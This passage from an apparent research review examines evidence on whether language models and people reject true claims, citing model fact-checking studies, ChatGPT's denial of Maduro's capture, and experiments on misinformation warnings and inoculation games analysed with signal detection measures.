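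Even the improvement from training may depend partly on a shortcut. In the training pair that *Beyond Belief* prints, the false notice says that a university is closing and that a financial aid form is due by 5 p.m. that day, while the genuine one says that registration is open for a volunteer fair. A model could tell these apart by their urgency. A fair test would need many genuine notices with alarming deadlines, which are the equivalent of surprising truths.

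## How released models judge true statements and real news

The experiments described so far changed a model or its prompt and measured the effect. Researchers who test released models have only the finished version to study, so they can't isolate the effect of any one kind of training. But they can find out whether users will encounter reversed errors. Tests of models from 2023 found many of these errors. Later tests have produced conflicting results, partly because they gave the models different tasks.

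### Early signs of scepticism

Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, gave models a passage and a statement, and asked whether the statement was true according to the passage. They turned each of 2,290 yes-or-no questions, most of which need several steps of reasoning, into two statements, one with the right answer and one with the wrong answer. Judging either statement takes the same knowledge, so a model with no leaning toward "true" or "false" should do about equally well on both.

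All three models rejected true statements more often than they accepted false ones. GPT-4 rejected 26% of the true statements and accepted 18% of the false ones. ChatGPT rejected 47% and accepted 22%, and the small open model Mistral 7B rejected 57% and accepted 27%. ChatGPT judged both "yes" and "no" to be false answers to the question of whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen.

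Song and colleagues speculate that the cause is how developers train the models, not the models' size. A simpler explanation is that a model that can't finish the reasoning finds no support for either statement and rejects both. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when models checked the premises of questions. Two further results fit this explanation. The leaning toward rejection was weaker on a second, easier set of questions. And when each model rewrote the passage and the question in its own words before judging, GPT-4 often reported that it had found no relevant information. Its denials of true statements then rose from 26% to 45%, while its acceptance of false ones fell from 18% to 10%. Its ability to tell true statements from false ones barely changed (d′ went from about 1.6 to 1.4), but it leaned further toward rejection (c rose from 0.1 to 0.6).

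Because the passage supplied the facts, this test is weak evidence of whether the models doubted truths they had learned in training. Tests on news come closer to measuring this, and in them the models more often expressed uncertainty about true claims than denied them. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used an early 2023 version of ChatGPT to check 40 real headlines about US politics, half of them true. Each prompt presented a headline as a claim the user had seen that day and asked whether it was likely to be true.

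| Headlines | ChatGPT answered "true" | Unsure | ChatGPT answered "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

How sceptical ChatGPT appears depends on how its unsure answers are counted. If only flat denials count as rejections, it rejected 20% of the truths and 90% of the falsehoods, so it distinguished between them well. If unsure answers count too, it rejected 85% of the truths and all of the falsehoods.

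Many of ChatGPT's unsure answers were probably appropriate, because the true headlines were more recent than the false ones and so less likely to be in its training data. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem". With so few headlines and this difference in age, the test can't distinguish doubt about truths from ignorance of recent events.

The errors still affected readers. In the experiment, 2,159 Americans rated either whether they believed each headline or whether they would share it. Compared with seeing no fact-checks, seeing ChatGPT's verdicts lowered belief by 13 percentage points in the four true headlines it had wrongly labeled false, and raised belief by 9 points in the two false headlines it had labeled uncertain. Overall, the verdicts did not make participants better at telling true headlines from false ones.

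Fact-checks written by a person worked much better than ChatGPT's. They widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in the true ones by 16 points. Readers evidently needed confirmation of true headlines more than warnings about false ones, and ChatGPT had confirmed only three true headlines. The comparison slightly favors the human fact-checks because they were always correct. The researchers also collected the data on them a year later.

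An open model was similarly hesitant. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, had Llama 3.1 8B judge 500 claims from memory. It answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of them, called 133 refuted, and called 99 supported. A version of the system that first retrieved documents also refuted 108 of those 133 claims, and it found support for 142 claims overall. The model had therefore refuted at most 25 of those 142 from memory.

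The retrieval system first has Llama write an imaginary fact-checking article, then looks for real documents that resemble it. When Bakke and Heggelund told Llama to write an article supporting each claim, it sometimes refused because it judged the claim false. The system could therefore miss evidence for a surprising truth that the model doubts. But its final verdicts changed little whichever way they slanted the articles.

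### Fifteen models and a fact-checker's archive

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of 15 models on 6,137 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer that they did not have enough information.

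The researchers scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. Each F1 score combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating with what share of the claims deserving the rating received it. A perfect score is 1. When the models worked from memory, standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32, and the best model that reasoned before answering, OpenAI's o1, scored 0.38.

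These scores are low, but they don't show the direction of the errors. Rating a true claim "mostly true" lowers the score as much as rating it "false". DeVerna and colleagues report results for each rating only for the best and worst models. The worst, Llama 3.2 3B, correctly rated almost none of the 639 claims that PolitiFact had rated "true". Its reported precision and recall imply that it rated about 70% of all the claims "mostly false", although PolitiFact had given only 15% of them that rating. Many of the true claims were probably among them. This is a strong leaning toward disbelief, but the model is very small and could hardly do the task.

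The best performer, a version of GPT-4o that could search the web and was given summaries of PolitiFact articles, rated 95% of the true claims correctly. Across the models, adding the summaries more than tripled the average score. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and in 98% of cases the six summaries supplied included the right one. The models may have done little more than find the matching summary and copy its verdict. The result shows that they will accept a true claim when a trusted source confirms it, but not that they can weigh the evidence themselves.

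Web search without the summaries, which is closer to what ordinary users get, raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.76. Almost half of its answers with search linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. Search did not improve the scores of Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited a source.

A model could also learn to doubt claims from archives like PolitiFact's, without any anti-myth training. In this sample, PolitiFact rated only a quarter of the claims "true" or "mostly true", and 60% "mostly false" or worse. Fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking, so their articles quote far more falsehoods than ordinary writing does. A model that has learned to write like a debunker could treat claims elsewhere as equally likely to be false. The prompt in this test could plausibly trigger that habit, because it told each model that it was an AI fact checker.

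### Newer models on plain facts

The best evidence against a general leaning toward disbelief comes from a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Suzgun, Gur, Bianchi and colleagues. They gave 24 models 13,000 questions, some of which asked whether a factual statement was true. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onward correctly judged 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones. Older models scored 84.8% on true statements and 71.5% on false ones.

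The table shows discrimination and criterion calculated from these results and those of Song and colleagues. The values for groups of models are approximate because they come from averages.

| Test | Models | Truths accepted | Falsehoods accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about a passage | Mistral 7B | 43% | 27% | 0.4 | +0.39 |
| Statements about a passage | ChatGPT | 53% | 22% | 0.8 | +0.35 |
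| Statements about a passage | GPT-4 | 74% | 18% | 1.6 | +0.14 |
| Plain factual statements | Before May 2024 | 85% | 29% | 1.6 | −0.23 |
| Plain factual statements | May 2024 onward | 91% | 9% | 2.7 | +0.01 |

The models that Song and colleagues tested date from 2023, so they belong to the same generation as the older group. Models of that generation leaned toward "false" when judging inferences from a passage but toward "true" when judging plain facts. The threshold for answering "true" evidently differs from task to task, as the refusal rate did for Apple's on-device model.

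The newer models accepted more true statements and fewer false ones than the older models did. Their criterion was higher, as it would be if developers had trained them to be more sceptical, but discrimination rose much more. The newer models' criterion was also almost exactly zero, the ideal value for an even mix of true and false statements. If developers' efforts against falsehoods contributed to these changes, they did not, on balance, make the models worse at judging ordinary facts.

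Three versions of Claude were exceptions, doing worse on true statements than on false ones in the study's preprint, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), which covers 15 models. The scoring counted "undeterminable" as correct for a false statement but not for a true one, so some of that difference may come from models saying they couldn't tell rather than calling true statements false. The researchers also didn't choose the true statements for being surprising, so the test could miss cases where models reject truths that sound like folklore.

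The same study also tested whether models would acknowledge a user's beliefs. The user said "I believe that" followed by a statement, and the question was only whether the user believed it. The newer models were 34% less likely to acknowledge the belief when the statement was false than when it was true, and tended to correct the fact instead of answering the question. When the belief belonged to someone else, such as a person called Mary, the difference was under 2%. In this study, the newer models seem to have been correcting statements that really were false, since they rejected few true ones.

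### Real news that looks like gossip

Celebrity news is a better test of surprising truths because it often looks made up. The website TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 almost an hour before the television networks confirmed it. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested whether four models current in early 2026 would treat real celebrity stories as fake.

Lai used articles labeled as real in GossipCop, an existing dataset of celebrity news. Of these, 1,421 were entertainment gossip and 379 were hard news, such as a report on the toxicology findings after the musician Prince's death. The models saw only the text of each article and had to answer "real" or "fake".

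| Model | Real entertainment news called fake | Real hard news called fake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 points |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, made few such errors and showed no meaningful difference between the two kinds of news. So a capable model can largely avoid these errors, although Lai's main comparison can't show how many fake articles Claude and Gemini accepted as real in return.

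Lai also tested DeepSeek on a separate set of 347 fake entertainment articles, and it recognised only 51% of them. It accepted 82.5% of the real ones, which gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 1.0 and a bias (c) of about −0.5. Overall, DeepSeek accepted entertainment news too readily, even though it called about one real story in six fake. It rejected those real stories because it was poor at telling real from fake, and lowering its threshold for acceptance further would have made it accept even more fakes.

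Lai also tested whether the models labeled real entertainment news fake because it was written like gossip. DeepSeek rewrote 50 real entertainment articles in the style of hard news, and all four models judged both versions. If the style were the cause, the models should have labeled fewer of the rewritten articles fake. But DeepSeek labeled 10% fake both before and after the rewriting, and GPT-5.2 went from 22% to 32%. This counts against the style explanation, though the rewritten articles were also about 40% shorter, and the lost details may have made them less convincing.

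The models' stated reasons suggest that the subject, rather than the style, led to their wrong verdicts. Lai read 85 of the wrong verdicts from DeepSeek and GPT-5.2. In about a third, the model treated claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify, and in about a quarter it treated entertainment journalism as inherently unreliable. A few verdicts showed both patterns, and the remaining third showed neither. Only one person classified the verdicts, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. Still, treating an unverifiable claim as fake is the same mistake that GPT-4 made when it could no longer see the passage.

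DeepSeek reversed 77 of 155 wrong verdicts, or about half, when a new prompt cast it as an expert fact-checker of entertainment news. It recognised fake articles about as often as before (54% of the time, up from 51%). Telling the model only that celebrity news is often verifiable had not reliably helped.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Lai tried the new prompt only on real articles that DeepSeek had earlier called fake, so the result leaves out any new errors on the 1,172 articles it had judged correctly. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same prompt corrected 3 of 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones. DeepSeek's verdicts were also unstable. When Lai reran the original prompt on the 249 articles DeepSeek had called fake, it changed its verdict on 94, although the settings were meant to remove randomness. The 155 were the articles it called fake both times, but a third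 run of the old prompt would probably have reversed some of those verdicts too.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, the magazine WIRED asked the free versions of four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the answers. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said that Maduro was still in power and suggested that the user had been confused by sensational headlines and "social media misinformation".

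The search service Perplexity also rejected the premise and attributed any such reports to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude, by contrast, said it would search for recent developments, listed ten news sources, and summarised the morning's events correctly, according to WIRED's article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Google's Gemini also answered correctly, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

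This is a clear example of a reversed error. The claim was true and major news organisations were reporting it, but ChatGPT rejected it as misinformation. There are three explanations for the error, and they could all be partly right.

**The knowledge cutoff.** WIRED called the wrong answers expected behaviour, because a model knows nothing about events after its training data ends. For the version of ChatGPT that WIRED used, that was September 2024. The cutoff explains why the model had no record of the capture, but not why it treated the missing record as proof. By Bayes' rule,

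odds after finding no record = odds before × P(no record | it happened) / P(no record | it did not happen)

If the capture of a president had taken place in 2023, a model trained on news up to September 2024 would almost certainly have a record of it. The fraction would be close to zero, and finding no record would be an excellent reason to deny the claim. For an event in 2026, the model would have no record whether or not it happened, so the fraction is 1 and the missing record isn't evidence either way. ChatGPT's reply would have been sensible if the user had been asking about 2023. A model that doesn't account for the time since its cutoff would make this mistake about any recent event, even without training against myths.

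**Failure to search.** CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, disputes WIRED's explanation. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the answer probably changed because ChatGPT searched this time. Searching costs money and slows the answer, and automated systems determine which questions need it.

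Perplexity's error may have had a similar cause. A spokesman told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so given it fewer computing resources. CJR infers that something in the question's wording or context set off the filter. If the surprising content set it off, the system treated a true claim as suspect before the model processed it. But fraud filters also react to unusual traffic, regardless of content.

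Failure to search explains why ChatGPT was wrong on one day and right on another, and why it did worse than Claude. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT gave a wrong answer instead of replying that it had no information about events after September 2024, which a model can do without searching.

**A learned habit of debunking.** This explanation best accounts for the form of ChatGPT's answer. ChatGPT reported that it knew of no capture, but it also told the user what had "actually" happened and gave a reason for the user's supposed mistake. Fact-checking articles and the corrections in debunking data do the same. Because the model had no record of the capture, the question resembled the false-premise questions that some developers train models to reject.

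One report suggests that a model can reject real news even after searching for it. Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, asked ChatGPT on about 5 January whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture, but called the reports speculative and rejected the premise. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. If this account is accurate, neither the training cutoff nor a failure to search can fully explain ChatGPT's answer. But this is a single answer described second-hand, and the Tow Center got a correct one at about the same time.

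### Similar denials

Other denials suggest that models may reject recent news even when it doesn't resemble a myth or a conspiracy theory. *Belief in the Machine* mentions that GPT-4o denied that John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which was announced after the model's training cutoff. The award resembled neither, though it surprised many people because it went to pioneers of artificial neural networks.

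*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the personal blog Howling Infinite, describes a dispute in 2026. The writer asked a chatbot to check a meme about Japan's government under its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The chatbot called the meme false and also denied that Takaichi, who had taken office in October 2025, was prime minister. A month later it accepted that she was, but on the same day it insisted that Maduro was still president of Venezuela. This is one person's account of one chatbot, so it can't show how common such disputes are. A change of prime minister is ordinary political news, so denying it looks more like reliance on outdated information than suspicion of myths. The request to check a meme may also have put the chatbot in the role of a fact-checker.

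Developers advertise web search as the remedy. OpenAI states that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and Anthropic's documentation says search gives Claude access to content beyond its cutoff. CJR reports that AI companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search. Even a good rule for that decision wouldn't determine what a model should answer when it doesn't search and has no record of the event.

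### Telling the three explanations apart

A researcher could start by turning search off and asking a model about pairs of events from after its training cutoff, one real and one invented. The model can tell them apart only by how plausible each sounds, so its d′ (a measure of how well it separates true from false) should be close to zero. It could accept both or deny both, but the right answer is that it can't know. A model that denies dull events, such as the result of a minor election, as firmly as dramatic ones, such as an invasion, is probably misreading its cutoff. If it says it can't know about the election but calls the invasion misinformation, a debunking habit is a more likely explanation.

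Including today's date and the model's own cutoff in the prompt would also help show why it denies recent events. If the denials stop, the model had not allowed for the time since its cutoff. Denials caused by a habit of debunking should continue even when the prompt gives both dates.

Researchers could next supply the evidence, either by forcing a search before every answer or by pasting several reliable news reports into the prompt. If the answers were then correct, that would suggest the original error came mainly from failing to search. If they still talked of misinformation, as Republic World described, that would suggest debunking was the cause. The researchers would need to repeat each question many times, since Lai's results show how often a model can change its verdict on identical text.

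Testing a model on events from before its cutoff rules out the first two explanations. In January 1990, after invading Panama, US forces captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Any large model's training data covers this many times, so the model needs no search to confirm it. A model that called it misinformation would be showing only a debunking habit. Accepting it would be weaker evidence against such a habit, because the habit may appear only on topics that the training data barely covers.

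### Why the cause remains unknown

Even if a released model clearly had a habit of debunking, we couldn't conclude that anti-myth training caused it. The habit could also come from fact-checking articles in the pretraining text, training on false-premise questions, a developer's hidden instructions to be careful about political news, or human raters who preferred confident corrections. All of these influence a released model at once. To isolate one, researchers would need two copies of a model that differ only in that influence, as Murray and colleagues had when they removed the rebuttals from Tülu 3's public training data. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release such pairs.

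Comparing different companies' models can't isolate the effect of training against myths. DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 doubted more real entertainment news than Claude and Gemini did, but the four models differ in pretraining text, size and later training. All four developers have presumably tried to stop their models from repeating falsehoods, so that effort alone can't explain why two of the models doubted more of the news.

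Comparing older models with newer ones has a similar weakness. The newer models in the study by Suzgun and colleagues rejected fewer truths than the older ones, which counts against the idea that training against falsehoods always makes models reject more truths. But newer models also know more, so they could have a higher threshold for accepting statements and still accept plain facts, while rejecting more of the truths they know less well.

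## Experiments on people: do warnings about misinformation reduce belief in the truth?

Psychologists can choose at random who sees a warning about misinformation, then ask everyone to rate the same true and false claims. Outside researchers can't make the equivalent comparison for ChatGPT, because they don't have a copy that never had a particular kind of training. Several experiments on people have found that warnings lower belief in both true and false claims. The loss of belief in true claims is usually small, and some kinds of training for people seem to avoid it.

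### Six messages in three countries

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran the same experiment on 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Each participant was either in a control group or in one of six groups that saw two posts against misinformation on a mock Facebook page.

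Three groups saw familiar kinds of message: a fact-check that named the politician or outlet behind a false claim, tips for spotting fake news, or news coverage of misinformation. The other three saw redesigned versions that the researchers hoped would cause less doubt about true claims. The redesigned fact-check focused on the claim instead of its source, the tips were about biased news, and the coverage added that misinformation is not widespread.

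Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. The table shows by how many points each message lowered the average rating compared with the control group. A dash means no statistically significant change.

| Message | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check naming the source | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.21 | – |
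| Fact-check about the claim | 0.37 | – | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Tips for spotting fake news | 0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | 0.10 | – | 0.16 |
| News coverage of misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 | – | 0.13 |
| Coverage with context | 0.27 | 0.13 | – | 0.14 |

No message had a significant effect in Hong Kong, though the estimates pointed in similar directions. The redesigned messages did not reliably outperform the familiar ones in any country.

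Only the American fact-checks significantly widened the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims. In the United States, ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in true claims almost as much as in false ones, and in Poland it narrowed the gap.

Tips for spotting fake news were the only message that did not significantly reduce belief in true claims in either country. They could still have caused a reduction too small to detect, and they had little benefit.

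Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often people encounter false claims. Suppose a message lowers ratings of false claims by f points and of true claims by t points, and that misplaced belief and misplaced doubt are equally bad. The message then brings ratings closer to the truth overall only if the share of false claims, q, is high enough:

q > t / (t + f)

For the American fact-check that named the source, the unrounded estimates are 0.106 for true claims and 0.352 for false ones, so q must exceed 0.106/0.458, or about 23%. For ordinary news coverage, it must exceed about 47%. Hoes and colleagues point out that most people are much more likely to encounter reliable news than misinformation, so a message can improve judgement in an experiment with many false claims but worsen it in daily life.

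When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. The messages were brief, and more than a third of participants failed a check of whether they had noticed what was distinctive about the one they saw.

Another risk is that messages against misinformation often repeat the false claim. Hoes and colleagues note that repetition can make a falsehood more familiar and easier to recall, which may lead people to believe it. That would be the opposite of a reversed error, so a study of fact-checks has to count how often people believe false claims as well as how often they reject true ones.

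### Videos about generative AI

A warning may make people more suspicious without helping them tell what to be suspicious of. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video in which ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney produced a fake news story saying that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another watched the same tools produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. A control group watched no video.

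Participants then saw eight news items, each a headline with an image. Four were genuine, and four were false and made with AI. For each one, participants said whether the event had ever occurred.

The group that saw the Putin video called more items fake than the control group did. Its odds of answering "fake" were 16% higher, a difference of roughly four percentage points. The increase did not differ measurably between genuine and false news. The art video had a slightly smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

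However, when Tulin and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each person, neither differed significantly between the groups. The table reverses the sign of their c so that a higher value means more doubt.

| Group | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Art video | about 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Disinformation video | 0.14 | 0.22 |

(The paper prints a d′ of 0.52 for the art group, but that lies outside its own confidence interval, so the table gives the interval's midpoint.)

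The statistically significant result came from an analysis of about 7,000 separate ratings, eight from each person. Treating one person's ratings as independent can make a small difference look more certain than it is. The trial therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the video raised the threshold for belief. It gives no sign that the video made people better at telling genuine news from false. Participants in all three groups could barely tell the two apart, so they could hardly have directed their doubts mainly at the false news.

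### Where people start

The harm from extra doubt depends partly on whether people already doubt too much. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay combined 303 results from 67 papers, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. They used ratings from people who had received no intervention.

People were generally good at telling true news from false. With all ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, false news averaged 0.36 and true news 0.60. A perfect judge would have rated false news 0 and true news 1, so the average error was 0.36 on false news and 0.40 on true news. People therefore erred slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Among the participants with individual records, 59% leaned toward doubt and 35% toward belief.

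Pfänder and Altay conclude that there may be more to gain from raising belief in true news than from lowering belief in false news. But the result depends on which news the researchers chose. Most studies took their false items from fact-checking sites. Three papers instead collected headlines as news outlets published them and had people and fact-checkers judge them soon afterwards. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true from false, and they were more inclined to believe headlines than to doubt them. All three papers were American, so the selection method may not be the only difference, but it could easily matter. If the false items in a test are easy to spot, most of the remaining mistakes will be about true ones, whether the test is of people or of a language model.

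Fourteen of the papers separated headlines that favoured a participant's own political side from headlines that favoured the other side. People showed no significant lean toward belief or doubt when the news favoured their own side. When it favoured the other side, they leaned toward doubt by 0.58 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for all news. They were about equally good at telling true from false in both cases. Pfänder and Altay argue from this that excessive doubt about news people disagree with is a larger problem than gullibility about news they like.

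In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng propose calculating c separately for claims that agree with a person's beliefs and claims that conflict with them, then taking the difference. An intervention could leave the average c unchanged while making people more credulous about claims that agree with their beliefs and more suspicious of the others.

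Surprising truths, like unwelcome news, conflict with what the person or model judging them already believes. An average c over all claims could therefore hide a much higher threshold for accepting surprising truths.

Gawronski and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Americans were good at judging whether political claims were true but no better than chance at choosing true ones to share. They were more reluctant to share claims than to believe them, but this extra caution did not make their choices more accurate. Similarly, a warning in *Beyond Belief* improved models' credibility ratings but not their choice of which notices to act on.

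### The dispute over inoculation games

The longest argument over whether people learn to tell true from false or only become more doubtful concerns online games. The games are based on inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to a weakened form of manipulation makes people resistant to the real thing, much as a vaccine prepares the immune system. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake news business and wins followers with six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation.

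Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing the game. Some of those studies did not report ratings of true headlines or left them out of the main analysis, so they could not show whether players had become better at telling true headlines from false ones or just more suspicious of headlines in general.

Studies need to measure belief in true headlines, but how they combine it with belief in false ones also matters. Many subtract the average rating of false news from that of true news, and this gap can change when only the threshold for accepting a claim moves. The invented model with a d′ of 1.53 accepted 90% of truths and 40% of myths at a c of −0.51, a gap of 50 points. At a c of zero, it would accept 78% and 22%, and the gap would grow to 56 points even though the model had learned nothing about which claims are true.

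Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, separated the two effects by reanalysing five earlier papers. They measured discrimination by AUC, and the lean toward doubt by an index called B″D. If H is the share of true headlines accepted and F the share of false ones accepted, then

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

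The index runs from −1, when the judge accepts everything, to 1, when the judge rejects everything. Unlike c, it does not assume that support for claims follows bell curves. The table shows most of the groups. Where people took several later tests, the "after" figures are averages.

| Group | People | AUC before | AUC after | B″D before | B″D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, online players | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
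| *Bad News*, 2020 experiment | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Control group | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, first 2021 experiment | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Control group (Tetris) | 60 | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| *Bad News*, second 2021 experiment | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Control group (Tetris) | 56 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| *Go Viral!*, online players | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
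| *Go Viral!*, experiment | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Control group (Tetris) | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games make people call more news of every kind false and do not make them better at telling true news from false. The evidence for the first claim is strong. B″D rose in all eight groups of players they examined, by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.04 in the five control groups.

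The second half is less secure. AUC did not fall in any group of players and rose by 0.02 on average, while it barely changed in the control groups. Experiments with 50 or 100 players are too small to detect a gain of that size reliably. The gain was clear in the largest group, though Modirrousta-Galian and Higham call it almost negligible. If support follows bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 1.7 to 1.9. But that group had no control group and rated only two true headlines. In the *Go Viral!* experiment, players did not discriminate better immediately after the game. A week later, they did better on a different set of headlines, but so did people who had played Tetris.

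The techniques that the games teach may explain why players doubt true headlines. Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026), in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, point out that reputable outlets use emotional language too. They cite an analysis of 141,208 headlines about COVID-19 from sources such as the BBC and Reuters, which classed 52% as negative in sentiment, 30% as positive and 18% as neutral. A player who learns to distrust emotional headlines will therefore distrust many true ones. A model might similarly learn to reject whatever sounds like folklore.

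Inoculation researchers Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) responded with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, including tests of videos as well as games. They report that both formats consistently improved discrimination and did not make people more sceptical overall.

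The two analyses' findings on discrimination are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because pooling many experiments can reveal a small gain that most of them would miss alone. Their findings on bias do conflict. The larger analysis deserves more weight for its size, but Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' extended research group. If the false headlines in those experiments shared unrealistic signs of falsehood, training could have taught people to spot those signs without helping them much outside the experiments. Stafford has no evidence of this flaw, and the new analysis made him more inclined to think that inoculation works.

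Stafford goes too far in also counting the experiment by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation increases doubt without improving discrimination. Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, tips and news coverage, not inoculation games, and they compared average ratings instead of calculating d′ and c. Their American fact-checks did widen the gap between ratings of true and false claims.

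A broader comparison of interventions may eventually settle more of this. In June 2025, Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, presented early work on a pooled analysis of d′ and c that also covers warning labels and literacy lessons. They had data from 13 experiments and thought it was still unclear whether such interventions improve people's judgement or only make them more doubtful.

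### Practice that includes true news

A player of *Bad News* who wrongly doubts a true headline may never find out. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop the inoculation approach, added a short exercise after the game to correct this. Players rated some headlines, named any manipulation technique they saw, and then learned whether each headline was real and whether they had judged it correctly.

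Across six experiments, players who received feedback became better at telling real news from misinformation than players who did not. In the first two, which randomly assigned people to receive feedback, the improvement lasted at least a week and applied to both real news and misinformation. In the other four, which ran inside the games, it came mainly from better judgements of real news. These four compared players from different periods, so the groups could have differed in something other than feedback. Leder and colleagues confirmed the results with signal detection theory and report that feedback eliminated and even reversed undue doubt about real news.

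People can also learn from labelled examples without being taught any techniques. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues gave participants 64 true and false headlines. Participants studied some with their labels, then classified others and found out immediately whether they were right.

| Experiment | People | Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | Headlines went from easy to hard | Discrimination improved, on weak evidence |
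| 2 | 483 | Badges rewarded good performance | The effect shrank |
| 3 | 438 | Headlines went from hard to easy | Discrimination improved, on strong evidence |

The researchers suspect that the badges discouraged people in the second experiment by drawing attention to their falling scores as the headlines got harder. The training worked in two of three attempts, so it is not yet dependable, but it shows that people can improve when the examples include truths as well as falsehoods. Models also improved when Hu and colleagues trained them on paired questions, and *Beyond Belief* reports improvement in models trained on both false and genuine notices.

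Some warnings leave belief in true claims nearly unchanged even without practice. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested an inoculation about accuracy, which made people slightly better at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action. Their judgements of true statements stayed about the same, whether those statements supported action or delay. These analyses were exploratory and can't rule out a small loss.

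Fact-checks can even raise belief in the truth if they confirm true claims as well as refuting false ones. Human-written fact-checks had this effect in the experiment with ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines.

### How far the comparison with models goes

A small, brief effect in people doesn't imply a small one in models. People in these experiments saw two posts, watched a two-minute video or played a game for 15 minutes, whereas anti-myth training can use hundreds or thousands of examples, each of which adjusts the model's weights. The effects that Hoes and colleagues measured in Americans were gone within a week, perhaps because participants had returned to their usual mix of mostly true news, but a model's weights stay the same after training until someone trains it again.

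A larger dose does not necessarily cause more doubt, though. Most of the warnings told people that misinformation exists but not how to recognise it, so they resemble an instruction in a model's prompt more than fine-tuning. Practice with labelled headlines is closer to fine-tuning, and people's results were better with it. The human evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about training on myths alone than about training on a mixture of myths and truths.

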